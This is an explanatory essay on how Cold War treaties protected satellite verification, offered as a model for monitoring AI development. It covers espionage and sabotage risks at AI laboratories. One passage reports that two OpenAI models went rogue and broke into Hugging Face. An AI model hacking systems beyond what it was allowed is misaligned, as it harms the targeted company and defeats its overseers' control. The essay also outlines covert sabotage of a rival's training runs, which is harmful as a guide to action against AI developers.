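# Treaty protection of national technical means as a model for agreed monitoring of AI development

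## Why is it dangerous to watch a rival's AI laboratories covertly?

National technical means of verification are a state's own sensors, chiefly satellites and radio receivers, that it uses to check from outside another state's territory whether that state is keeping a treaty. In a series of arms-control treaties that began in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them in ways that would impede verification. Researchers who study how states might limit artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this arrangement. The United States and China lead AI development, and each has strong reasons to find out what the other's laboratories are doing, but no treaty gives either of them a way to do so, which leaves them with espionage.

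Suppose American investigators discover that a Chinese intelligence service has been inside the network of the leading American AI developer for months and has reached the machines training the company's next model. China may only want to track American progress. It may want to steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Or it may want to sabotage the training. The traces of the break-in could fit any of these aims, since an account that can read training results may also be able to copy the weights or corrupt the data. The American government has to respond before it knows China's aim, and the Chinese government would face the same problem if the roles were reversed.

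Some strategists already treat these aims as stages of one campaign. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a state might stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. The state would begin with espionage to learn what to target. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with weights or training data and hackers to quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious code that aimed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment without being detected. A rival that had read this plan would have good reason to treat a spy in its laboratories as a sign that sabotage may follow.

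Events have come close to the imagined case. On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The Financial Times reported the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, are at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its systems. Reuters could not verify either story, and neither describes a foreign intelligence service inside an AI laboratory.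 Such an attempt should still be expected. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, advises treating China as a competent actor with advanced espionage capabilities that will track American AI closely.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself frighten other states, which then arm or prepare in turn. Buchanan (2017) applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, arguing that two states that wish each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

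The argument starts from the fact that a serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare. In a post of the same title for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan explains that the attacker usually has to get into the target system in advance, study it, write code to fit it and sometimes test that code on a replica. The result does not transfer easily to another target. A state that wants even the option of attacking in a future crisis must therefore break in long beforehand. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, Kello's (2017) review of the book, retells the example of Nitro Zeus, an American operation from the early Obama years. It targeted Iran's Fordo nuclear facility and penetrated the country's financial, transport and air-defence systems, in case talks over uranium enrichment failed.

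Defenders also have a reason to break into a rival's computers. A hacking technique is much less effective once the other side knows about it, so the best protection is to discover an attack while the attacker is still planning it. The US National Security Agency once broke into the computers from which Chinese operators were launching their intrusions. It found past victims, future targets, the operators' tools and information about the operators themselves. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered whether the Chinese, if they had noticed, would have recognised this as a defensive act or feared something worse.

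The victim of a network intrusion can see that someone is inside, and perhaps who, but seldom why. According to Buchanan, policymakers then judge the intrusion by how far they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. None of these factors is evidence about that particular intrusion. If the network belonged to a leading AI developer and the rivals were Washington and Beijing, all three would probably push policymakers to assume the worst. That assumption would not be foolish, because the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a purely defensive intruder would have had. Kello adds that states in older rivalries could at least learn what weapons the other side had, even when they doubted its intentions, whereas in cyberspace they often know neither.

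The discovery of an intrusion can lead both sides to escalate. The victim may retaliate, or strike first because it believes the intruder is preparing an attack. It may also enter the intruder's networks to learn what else is planned, alarming the intruder in the same way.

How often this leads to conflict is disputed. In a discussion of Buchanan's book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*), the political scientist Jon Lindsay accepted Buchanan's account of why states break in but doubted that break-ins lead to escalation. He noted that states hit by disruptive attacks or large espionage campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly and with restraint. He also cited war games in which American officials and officers held back from cyber operations early in a crisis because these seemed too provocative, and later because conventional force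 seemed more effective. An intruder also has a reason to avoid sabotage, since a failed attempt exposes the methods its spying depends on. Cold War espionage, despite its cost, also taught each side what the other cared about.

Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but cited cases in which officials had misread intrusions. When Russian spies copied material from unclassified American networks in the late 1990s, the deputy secretary of defence, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998 senior officials feared that break-ins at military networks, codenamed Solar Sunrise, were the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

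AI agents that can hack on their own create a new way to blame the wrong culprit. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reports that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that two of its models had gone rogue and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. For some days beforehand, the public knew that an AI agent had carried out the break-in but not whose agent it was. However, Nina Kollars, another of the roundtable's reviewers, suggested that a government unsure whether a state is behind an attack may choose not to escalate.

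The record up to 2018 therefore supports Lindsay's view of ordinary espionage, but it is weaker evidence about AI laboratories. As Lindsay noted, Buchanan himself thought the worst dynamics might appear only when an intrusion touches the most vital systems during the most unstable crises. A race towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) could create both conditions if governments came to believe that the winner would dominate the loser. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that either power would start a preventive war: both have nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack might not destroy the rival's programme. It still warns that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quick to act in a crisis.

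Keeping spies out would not remove the danger either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American superintelligence project faces a dilemma. If espionage succeeds, adversaries can keep pace by stealing. If it fails, they may use military force against a project they cannot see into. The paper considers complete blindness unlikely, because energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements all reveal something. But partial information is also dangerous, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and give no warning. The same article observes that spying to monitor a rival's progress differs little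 from stealing secrets to get there first. Each side therefore has good reason to fear the other's spying, even though it benefits when the other knows enough to stay calm.

### What an agreement would let each side watch

Arms control suggests a way to reduce this danger. The parties agree which forms of monitoring are lawful and promise not to obstruct them or hide from them what the treaty covers. A state can then learn some of what it needs without a break-in, and its rival has less reason to mistake the monitoring for an attack. It is uncertain whether a similar agreement on AI would lead to fewer break-ins.

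This checking is called verification, which means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask that a violation be very likely to trigger a warning, and that the warning come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

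Wasil and colleagues consider two violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. For the largest models, it uses great numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips, in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Compute is the work these chips do in training a model or running it afterwards. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An agreement could set a ceiling in FLOP above which a training run needs permission or is banned. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Declared compute is what a state reports about its chips, data centres and large training runs. Chips and buildings are bulky and stay in place, while a thief can copy a model's weights as a file. This is part of the reason compute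 is attractive to monitor, since a state could in principle count a rival's chips without touching its models.

States can do the watching in three ways, which differ in where the sensor sits and in what the watched side has to do.

**National technical means** require no cooperation from the watched state except that it not interfere with them. The standard examples are photoreconnaissance satellites and electronic surveillance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that they yield physical measurements which trained experts can check independently. According to Kello, a satellite can assess an enemy's troop movements from afar, but a state has to get deep into an enemy's computers to assess its cyber weapons. An AI laboratory falls between these two cases, because a satellite can photograph its buildings but not its code.

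Writers on AI often use the term "national technical means" more broadly than treaties do. Wasil and colleagues apply it to any method that works without the suspected state's approval, including whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence, and estimates of a data centre's electricity use from grid data that spies have obtained. Stolen grid data does not qualify in the narrower treaty sense. States could read a promise to protect national technical means in the broad sense as a promise to tolerate the intrusions that make covert monitoring dangerous.

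**Cooperative measures** are steps a country takes to make itself easier for another country to monitor. The monitoring country still uses its own sensors from outside, but it depends on the other's cooperation. In nuclear arms control, these steps included opening the roofs of missile shelters so that satellites could photograph the inside, and leaving telemetry (the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight) unencrypted. Similarly, if a country declared the locations of its large data centres, the other side would know where to point its satellites.

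**Access inside the facility** means that the watched side admits foreign or international inspectors, or accepts measuring devices inside the site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear power plants and interview scientists and employees. Arms controllers regard this level of monitoring as the gold standard, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means instead.

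On-chip mechanisms belong with access inside the facility, because the device that makes the measurement sits in the watched state's data centre, on hardware that the watched side owns and could tamper with. These mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Many would rely on attestation, in which the device uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement about its identity, software or work, so that others can check where the statement came from. People often compare on-chip mechanisms with satellites, and the two are similar in that a reader abroad can receive the report without an inspector entering the building.

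Proposals for AI agreements combine on-chip features with on-site inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents these features as an aid to data-centre inspections. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists them under continuous on-site verification, and says that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of on-chip features, tamper-proof cameras and in-person inspectors. Some of its mechanisms would also let an international body switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance, whereas reconnaissance satellites could only observe missiles, not disable them.

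## How did satellite reconnaissance become protected by treaty?

For most of the 1950s and 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether one state may photograph another from above without its consent. Neither government had conceded the argument when they signed two agreements in 1972 that depended on such photographs. By then both had been flying reconnaissance satellites for about ten years and had come to tolerate each other's without any rules, and the agreements gave this practice a legal basis.

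### From refusal to tolerance

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected this as a scheme for espionage. Moscow did have more to lose, since its military sites were secret and a good deal about American forces was already public. (The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 later permitted flights of this kind.)

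American planners were also working on a way to observe the Soviet Union without its permission. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, by Gallagher and Steinbruner, describes a 1950 RAND report which predicted that Soviet leaders would see reconnaissance satellites as a violation of sovereignty but would at first be unable to shoot them down. Their remaining choices would be diplomatic protest, attacks on ground stations or total war. RAND advised the government to plan the politics as carefully as the technology. Eisenhower's administration therefore planned to launch a scientific satellite first, in an orbit that avoided the Soviet Union, although a military one would have been ready sooner. The Soviet Union reached orbit first with Sputnik in October 1957, without asking any country's permission to pass overhead. Donald Quarles, a defence official, said the Soviets had "done us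 a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing that space was free to cross.

The Soviet Union responded differently to aircraft. In May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. When the French president, Charles de Gaulle, then asked Khrushchev about the cameras in a Sputnik orbiting over France, Khrushchev said he objected to aeroplane overflights, not to satellite surveillance. In other settings Soviet officials condemned both.

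That August the United States recovered the first film from CORONA, its first successful photographic satellite. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, the early CORONA satellites stayed up for about a day and returned their film to Earth in a capsule. The film could take several more days to reach the analysts in Washington. The pictures were coarse, and *Breakout Warning* (Perry 1977), a RAND study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, put the smallest object they could distinguish at about eight metres across. Even so, two missions in 1960 were enough to show that Soviet claims of superiority in strategic missiles were unfounded.

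Soviet diplomats responded at the United Nations by trying to outlaw reconnaissance from space. This account of the campaign comes from *Breakout*, William Harris's companion to Perry's study, which he drafted in late 1976 and finished in November 1977. The US government released the draft in 2025. Harris cites a Soviet writer, G. Zhukov, who in October 1960 invoked the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which states have sovereignty over their airspace. Zhukov argued that espionage remains unlawful when a satellite carries it out at high altitude. His argument was hard to dismiss because states had not agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins.

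The Soviet campaign against satellite reconnaissance eased in 1963. In July Khrushchev reportedly told a New York Times columnist that satellites could be used to inspect disarmament. Later that year the Soviet Union accepted a General Assembly resolution on outer space that omitted the ban on space espionage the Soviets had sought. By then they had their own photographic satellites, which such a ban would also have outlawed.

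The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 further strengthened the American position by making space free for all states to use and barring them from claiming any part of it. Gallagher and Steinbruner write that the United States accepted that the use of space should benefit all countries, that launching states were liable for damage, and that no state should interfere with another's space activities. In return, it gained a legal right to orbit reconnaissance satellites over other countries without asking them. Most states came to regard verifying arms control as a peaceful use of space. However, the treaty left most kinds of anti-satellite weapons legal, and it did not mention spying.

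### Why the agreements do not mention satellites

Soviet negotiators introduced the phrase "national technical means" in November 1961, according to Robert Perry's draft of October 1976. They offered "existing national technical means" as an alternative to international inspection of a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Until then, all the major powers had accepted, at least in principle, that inspection teams were the only way to enforce disarmament. The 1963 test ban did not provide for inspectors. It excluded underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to inspect for them. The Soviet Union would allow only a few token visits and regarded anything more as espionage.

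The United States took several years to accept the same approach for missiles. In 1964 it proposed a freeze on strategic delivery systems that required on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that satellites could verify compliance with a limit on missile launchers. President Johnson accepted this in 1967 as a basis for informal talks, although the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not yet agree. Confidence grew as the pictures improved. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because its analysts were sure that CORONA would have shown them.

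The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. During 1970, Soviet negotiators rejected every American proposal for on-site inspection, except a rule that let either side request an inspection and the other refuse it. They also explained informally that they took "national means" to exclude espionage, and gave the U-2 as an example. A U-2 and a satellite could photograph the same missile base, so the distinction depended on how a side obtained the information. By that standard, breaking into an AI laboratory's network is more like a U-2 flight than a satellite pass.

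The American government wanted to tell Congress and the public that it could detect cheating, but its satellites were so secret that officials could not admit they existed. They called this admission the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed that the agency develop an openly acknowledged satellite solely to check that both countries kept the treaty. The government could then keep its existing satellites secret and still have evidence it could show if it had to accuse Moscow of a violation.

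The government turned Paine down. When NASA later wanted to revive the idea, the Department of the Air Force's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of notes for an interagency meeting, advised against it, partly because an early agreement would leave no time to build the satellite. (The NRP was the secret satellite programme run by the National Reconnaissance Office.) The undated *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites* raises a stronger objection to a declared satellite of this kind. Sharp pictures would show the Soviet Union what to hide, while blurred ones, with a resolution of five or six feet, would probably not prove a violation. The paper also credits Harris with the argument that naming one satellite as the verification satellite would remove legal protection from all the others, which Moscow could then treat as spy satellites.

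The vague phrase "national means" avoided that problem, and the two delegations understood each other well enough. In May 1969 an American steering committee authorised its negotiators to say that the phrase included "information-gathering satellites", but forbade them to reveal how well the satellites worked. The committee also planned to tell the NATO allies that the phrase referred mainly to these satellites. Officials did not tell the American public that the satellites existed.

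Senior Pentagon officials Tucker, McLucas and colleagues defended this arrangement in *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance* as the agreements neared signature. They argued that announcing the satellites' existence would win no support for ratification, because everyone whose vote mattered already knew or assumed that they existed. But an announcement might embarrass Soviet leaders in front of their own military and security services and force them to object, and it might lead other countries to start a movement to declare the satellites illegal. The officials also doubted that anyone could enforce a line between admitting that the satellites existed and describing what they could do.

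The National Reconnaissance Office's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972) describes how, by 8 June, the secretary of defence, the CIA, the State Department and the arms control agency had all come to favour a limited admission of satellite reconnaissance. On 17 June the office of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it. By then the president had already told Congress that the non-interference clause would protect, among other things, "a satellite in orbit used for verification". In a memo circulated by the National Reconnaissance Office (1972), Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, quoted this statement and told the agencies that the secrecy rules still applied. White House staff told the Joint Chiefs to treat the satellite as hypothetical. History News Network's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* explains that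 President Carter acknowledged satellite reconnaissance in 1978 because people doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance.

### The 1972 text

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive arms froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement contain the same three paragraphs on verification, differing only in the name of the document.

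The opening paragraph requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to provide assurance of compliance, in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither document defines the means or identifies the principles. The Soviets contributed the reference to international law, which worried the Americans because Soviet lawyers had argued for years that espionage from space was illegal.

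American negotiators planned to read a statement into the record that the article on national technical means required no change in how either side currently operated them, and working-level Soviet officials had agreed to stay silent. On 2 February 1972, according to the National Reconnaissance Office memo *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), the Soviet delegation changed its mind. If the Americans made the statement, it would reply that the article was adequate as it stood and that a country using its means legally needed no clarification. American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and the office of the secretary of defence wanted a formal one for the record. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred not to raise the subject. Major Harold Coyle, who wrote the memo, reported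 a concern that without a statement the Soviet Union might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening stations in other countries. The article went into the treaty without clarification.

In the next paragraph, each party undertakes not to interfere with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", a duty the United States had proposed. The protection therefore covers only sensors that a state uses to check compliance and uses lawfully. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties could bring cases of unintended interference to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for handling questions of compliance. They also adjusted the arms limits to accommodate sensors. A side agreement capped the power of large phased-array radars, which could guide interceptors, but exempted those used to track objects in space or to serve as national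 technical means.

The last paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that would hinder the other side's national technical means in checking whether a party is keeping that agreement. The rule leaves the parties free to keep other secrets, because a measure breaks it only if it is deliberate, interferes with the other side's sensors, and hides something relevant to a limit in the agreement.

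The paragraph then makes an exception, stating that the obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof, for example, could continue to do so. The idea goes back at least to the end of 1970, when American officials reported an informal understanding that neither side would conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. The exception made the rule easier to accept because neither side had to rebuild its factories to make work visible to satellites. But anyone alleging a violation had to know what the practice had been in May 1972. Foreseeing possible disputes, the American delegation made a formal statement on 20 May, six days before the signing, stressing that Article V mattered in particular for submarines while they were being fitted out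 or berthed.

### Why the agreements counted launchers and radars

Both governments cared about missiles and warheads, but the agreements mostly limited the things that held, fired or guided them. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes months to build and cannot move, so a satellite that misses it on one pass will probably photograph it on another. But a missile in a warehouse or a warhead under a nose cone might never be photographed.

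The ABM Treaty applied this approach extensively. Each side could defend two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. (A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.) Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at launch sites. Around the capital, the radars for missile defence had to be within six circular complexes no more than three kilometres across. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. The treaty banned mobile land-based launchers and radars. As The Space Review observes, checking the number of sites was fairly simple, because the American HEXAGON satellite, which photographed wide areas, would detect the construction of a new one.

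The Interim Agreement worked similarly. Neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 in operation, and it estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618 finished or under construction. The agreement froze the existing numbers without stating them, and each side relied on its own count of the other's launchers. To keep either side from putting bigger missiles in old silos, the parties agreed not to enlarge the silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, a change that a good photograph could reveal.

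The agreement did not ban mobile intercontinental missiles. The United States had wanted a ban because limits on these missiles would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The Americans settled for a statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, were also left out. Perry's draft reports that the United States would not include them because national technical means could not adequately confirm compliance. A ban on testing them might also have covered American reconnaissance satellites, which, like these missiles, released several objects in space when they sent back their film. CORONA carried two return capsules at the time, and HEXAGON was going to carry four. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office looked for a measurable difference between a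 film capsule and a warhead. He considered the time and place of release, weight, propulsion and atmospheric drag, but found no difference precise enough to write into a verifiable ban.

The choice of satellites and arms limits influenced each other. The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, then wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American negotiating proposals all assumed HEXAGON's photographs would be available, and the president restored the programme. The people who ran the satellites were less confident in them than the diplomats were, and one officer wanted the Office's representative in the talks to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do. Planners estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring an agreement would require six HEXAGON missions a year instead of four, largely to search built-up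 areas for mobile missile defences.

Harris writes that this reliance on what satellites could count tempted negotiators to limit what they could verify, even where other things mattered more to the strategic balance. He quotes the arms control agency's example that a limit on the number of launchers is easier to monitor than a limit on the type of warhead they carry.

### How much did the clauses protect?

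Harris was writing for officials who feared a Soviet "breakout", a sudden build-up beyond the treaty limits, and needed to know whether the United States would detect one in advance. He told them not to expect much help from the law. In his view, the clauses protected only what the agreements regulated, tolerated older methods of concealment, left Moscow free to call some satellite observation espionage, and gave weaker protection to sensors that were also useful for aiming weapons. His draft is unfinished and includes a note to add a summary of the "ambiguous evidence on active interference". His warnings are therefore best read as legal arguments, which the text of the agreements and the later behaviour of the two governments can help to test.

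His point about regulated subjects is strongest for concealment. The ban covers only measures that impede verification of "the provisions of this Treaty", so the Soviet Union and the United States could both lawfully hide an advance in submarine detection or a more accurate warhead. Harris even suggested that the wording authorizes deception about everything the agreements leave out.

He applied the same reasoning to interference, where it works less well. He argued that the parties had virtually no legal duty to leave a satellite alone while it gathered other kinds of intelligence. In theory, the Soviet Union could have jammed a satellite's camera over a battlefield in a third country and left it alone over the missile fields. But the same satellite may photograph silos on one pass and a war on the next, and damage during either pass would end its usefulness for verification, so only brief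 and carefully timed interference would fall outside the clause.

The ABM Treaty also limited more than the number of launchers, and some of its restrictions were hard to verify. Article VI forbids the parties to give other missiles or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". Soviet tests of anti-aircraft missiles therefore became a legitimate subject of verification. Allen, by then a major general, concluded that the United States had a firm obligation to provide the intelligence needed to detect such tests. He warned that this would be difficult. Photographs would reveal little, and the Soviet Union could suppress telemetry without giving grounds for protest, because anti-aircraft missiles often flew without it anyway.

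Harris reported that between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet Union set up a nationwide system, which the Americans called OMEGA, to control radio and radar emissions and hide activities from observation. The US National Security Agency listened in during the first HEXAGON mission and heard the satellite's purpose and the width of the strip it could photograph being entered into the warning system immediately. By 1974 the system was coordinating the concealment of missile transport and of signs of submarine construction at different sites. Harris concluded that OMEGA had come into operation just in time for its concealment practices to predate the agreements of May 1972 and so count as lawful under them.

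The text supports only part of that conclusion. The exception covers current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. That includes work in a covered submarine yard, but not switching off a radar when a satellite approaches or moving a missile under a tarpaulin, however long a country has been doing so. Such measures were unlawful if they were deliberate concealment that impeded verification of a treaty limit. Harris's broader reading, under which any concealment already in effect by May 1972 was exempt, would have removed much of the rule. Harris and Perry, both writing for RAND, agreed that Soviet concealment was growing. Perry wrote in his final report that it increased after 1968 and spread further after 1972. The exception for current practices would not excuse the new measures if they hid something the agreements limited. The two governments took disputes over such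 cases to the Standing Consultative Commission.

The agreements' reference to international law created a risk that Moscow would call satellite reconnaissance espionage. In a draft, Harris argues that the Soviet Union had long tolerated the satellites but had never accepted espionage from space as customary law, and that neither the United Nations resolution nor the 1972 agreements had changed its position. The best American cameras could resolve objects of about half a foot, while American intelligence believed that the best Soviet ones could resolve objects of about three feet. Harris suggests that if Moscow learned of the difference, it might challenge the American pictures as too sharp to count as observation. Harris also asks at what resolution observation becomes espionage, which the agreements do not specify.

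The text did contain a loophole, and the Pentagon officials who opposed disclosure in 1972 had noticed it too. But using it would have been awkward, because the agreements oblige each party to use national technical means and provide no other method of verification. Harris himself quotes a Soviet scholar who wrote in 1974 that verification by national means was to be carried out "primarily by satellite". Moscow also had its own satellites to lose, and American officials following the talks in 1970 noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". Tucker and colleagues thought that ten years of reconnaissance had produced acceptance in practice, and that the agreements strengthened it.

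The two governments' later conduct supports the more relaxed view. Gallagher and Steinbruner find that neither side ever attacked the other's satellites, even in the tense early 1980s. The Soviet Union had begun testing an anti-satellite weapon in 1968. It stopped in 1971, which Washington took as a sign of mutual restraint, but resumed in 1976. When several American satellites were temporarily blinded in 1975, some people accused the Soviet Union of using lasers, but the Defense Department later concluded that the most likely cause was a gas pipeline fire.

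It is harder to say how much of this restraint the clauses produced. The pause in Soviet testing began before the agreements existed, and Washington had practical reasons to hold back. A nuclear explosion in space would have damaged American satellites as well as Soviet ones, and Washington worried that a larger American programme would provoke a better Soviet weapon. The clauses probably helped by making an attack on a satellite a visible breach of a treaty. Perry thought the Soviet Union could not stop American overflights without being obvious about it, and that doing so would amount to publicly abandoning détente. He worried more about subtle interference that looked like a technical fault, which no legal rule could prevent unless someone could prove what had happened.

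A satellite photograph that shows how many silos a country has also shows where to aim at them. Harris feared that legal protection would weaken as the United States built satellites to support attacks on Soviet forces or battles in regional wars. KENNEN, a new satellite that sent its pictures to the ground almost at once instead of dropping film, was an obvious example of such a satellite. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, satellites that intercepted signals had already provided the positions of Syrian anti-aircraft missiles within two hours.

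The clauses in the 1972 text protect national technical means that a party uses lawfully to check compliance, even if the same sensors have other uses. Excluding sensors with other uses would have left the clauses almost nothing to protect, since Perry found that the United States had never designed a reconnaissance satellite specifically for treaty verification. Both governments knew that they were agreeing to tolerate each other's intelligence satellites.

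Harris's worry is more convincing in wartime, though for reasons that have little to do with law. Elsewhere in his draft he concedes that the Soviet Union would decide whether to attack a satellite mainly by how much it was contributing to the fighting, and only secondarily by its role in verification. There is some evidence that Moscow was uneasy. It resumed its anti-satellite tests in 1976, the year the first KENNEN satellite went into orbit, although Gallagher and Steinbruner connect the tests with a wider loss of faith in détente. They also note that the informal rules for space worked reasonably well as long as military satellites supported forces passively and took no direct part in war.

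Despite these doubts, Harris did not want the United States to give up on legal protection. Defeating concealment with better satellites was expensive, so he thought it worth extending the rules to more of what Washington feared Moscow would hide, wherever the United States had a fair chance of detecting the concealment. The additions he listed for a future agreement included designated test ranges, a ban on encryption and a list of designated verification systems. That last proposal is hard to reconcile with his own warning about a declared verification satellite, because a list that protected some satellites from accusations of spying would have left all the others open to them.

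## How were disputes over concealment settled?

The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments took most of their disputes, began work in Geneva in 1973 and met at least twice a year. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers. The two teams questioned each other and reported home, and nobody could overrule either side when they disagreed.

The ABM Treaty gave the commission several jobs, including agreeing on how to destroy surplus weapons and considering questions of compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This wording let a government ask about something odd without alleging a violation. At a secret hearing that the government declassified within weeks, Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that the commission spent most of its time on the practical details of carrying out the agreements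 and only a small part on complaints. The transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), also contains an official account of the complaints each side had made.

The commission met in private, and under its rules it could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim thought this made the exchanges unusually frank. The Soviets tolerated almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusation in public. However, secrecy caused problems at home. Senator Edmund Muskie observed at the hearing that the public was more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that all was well. The Pentagon had similarly conceded three years earlier, in a paper to the White House, that restricting the facts so tightly might have fed rumours and false allegations.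 Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, returned that paper with President Ford's approval.

A complaint usually began with a photograph or an intercepted signal, which American analysts compared with the text of the agreements. If they saw a possible problem, they passed it to a working group drawn from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the staff of the National Security Council. Serious or disputed cases went to a more senior panel. The president decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow. An intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to make sure its questions did not reveal how the United States got its information.

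In early 1977, for example, the United States saw a large net over a missile launcher that the Soviet Union was converting at a test range. The Americans complained that a net could hide an illegal increase in silo size. The Soviet side replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, and later took the net down.

Some complaints ended with an explanation instead. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building a new kind of silo near its existing missile fields, and worried that there might eventually be about 150 of them. President Nixon raised the silos with Brezhnev that June. The Soviets said they were hardened control posts from which crews would launch missiles based elsewhere, but the Americans could not confirm this at the time. Later intelligence supported the Soviet account, but the United States still feared that the silos could be converted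 to hold missiles, and did not close the matter until early 1977. The commission had given the Soviet Union a place to explain itself, but the United States accepted the explanation only when its own intelligence supported it.

### Covers over silos and submarines

The United States had placed shelters over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work since 1962. The early ones measured 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, while strengthening the silos, it began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union complained through diplomats in 1973, and in the commission in January 1975, that the shelters were deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters kept the weather off while concrete cured and workers welded.

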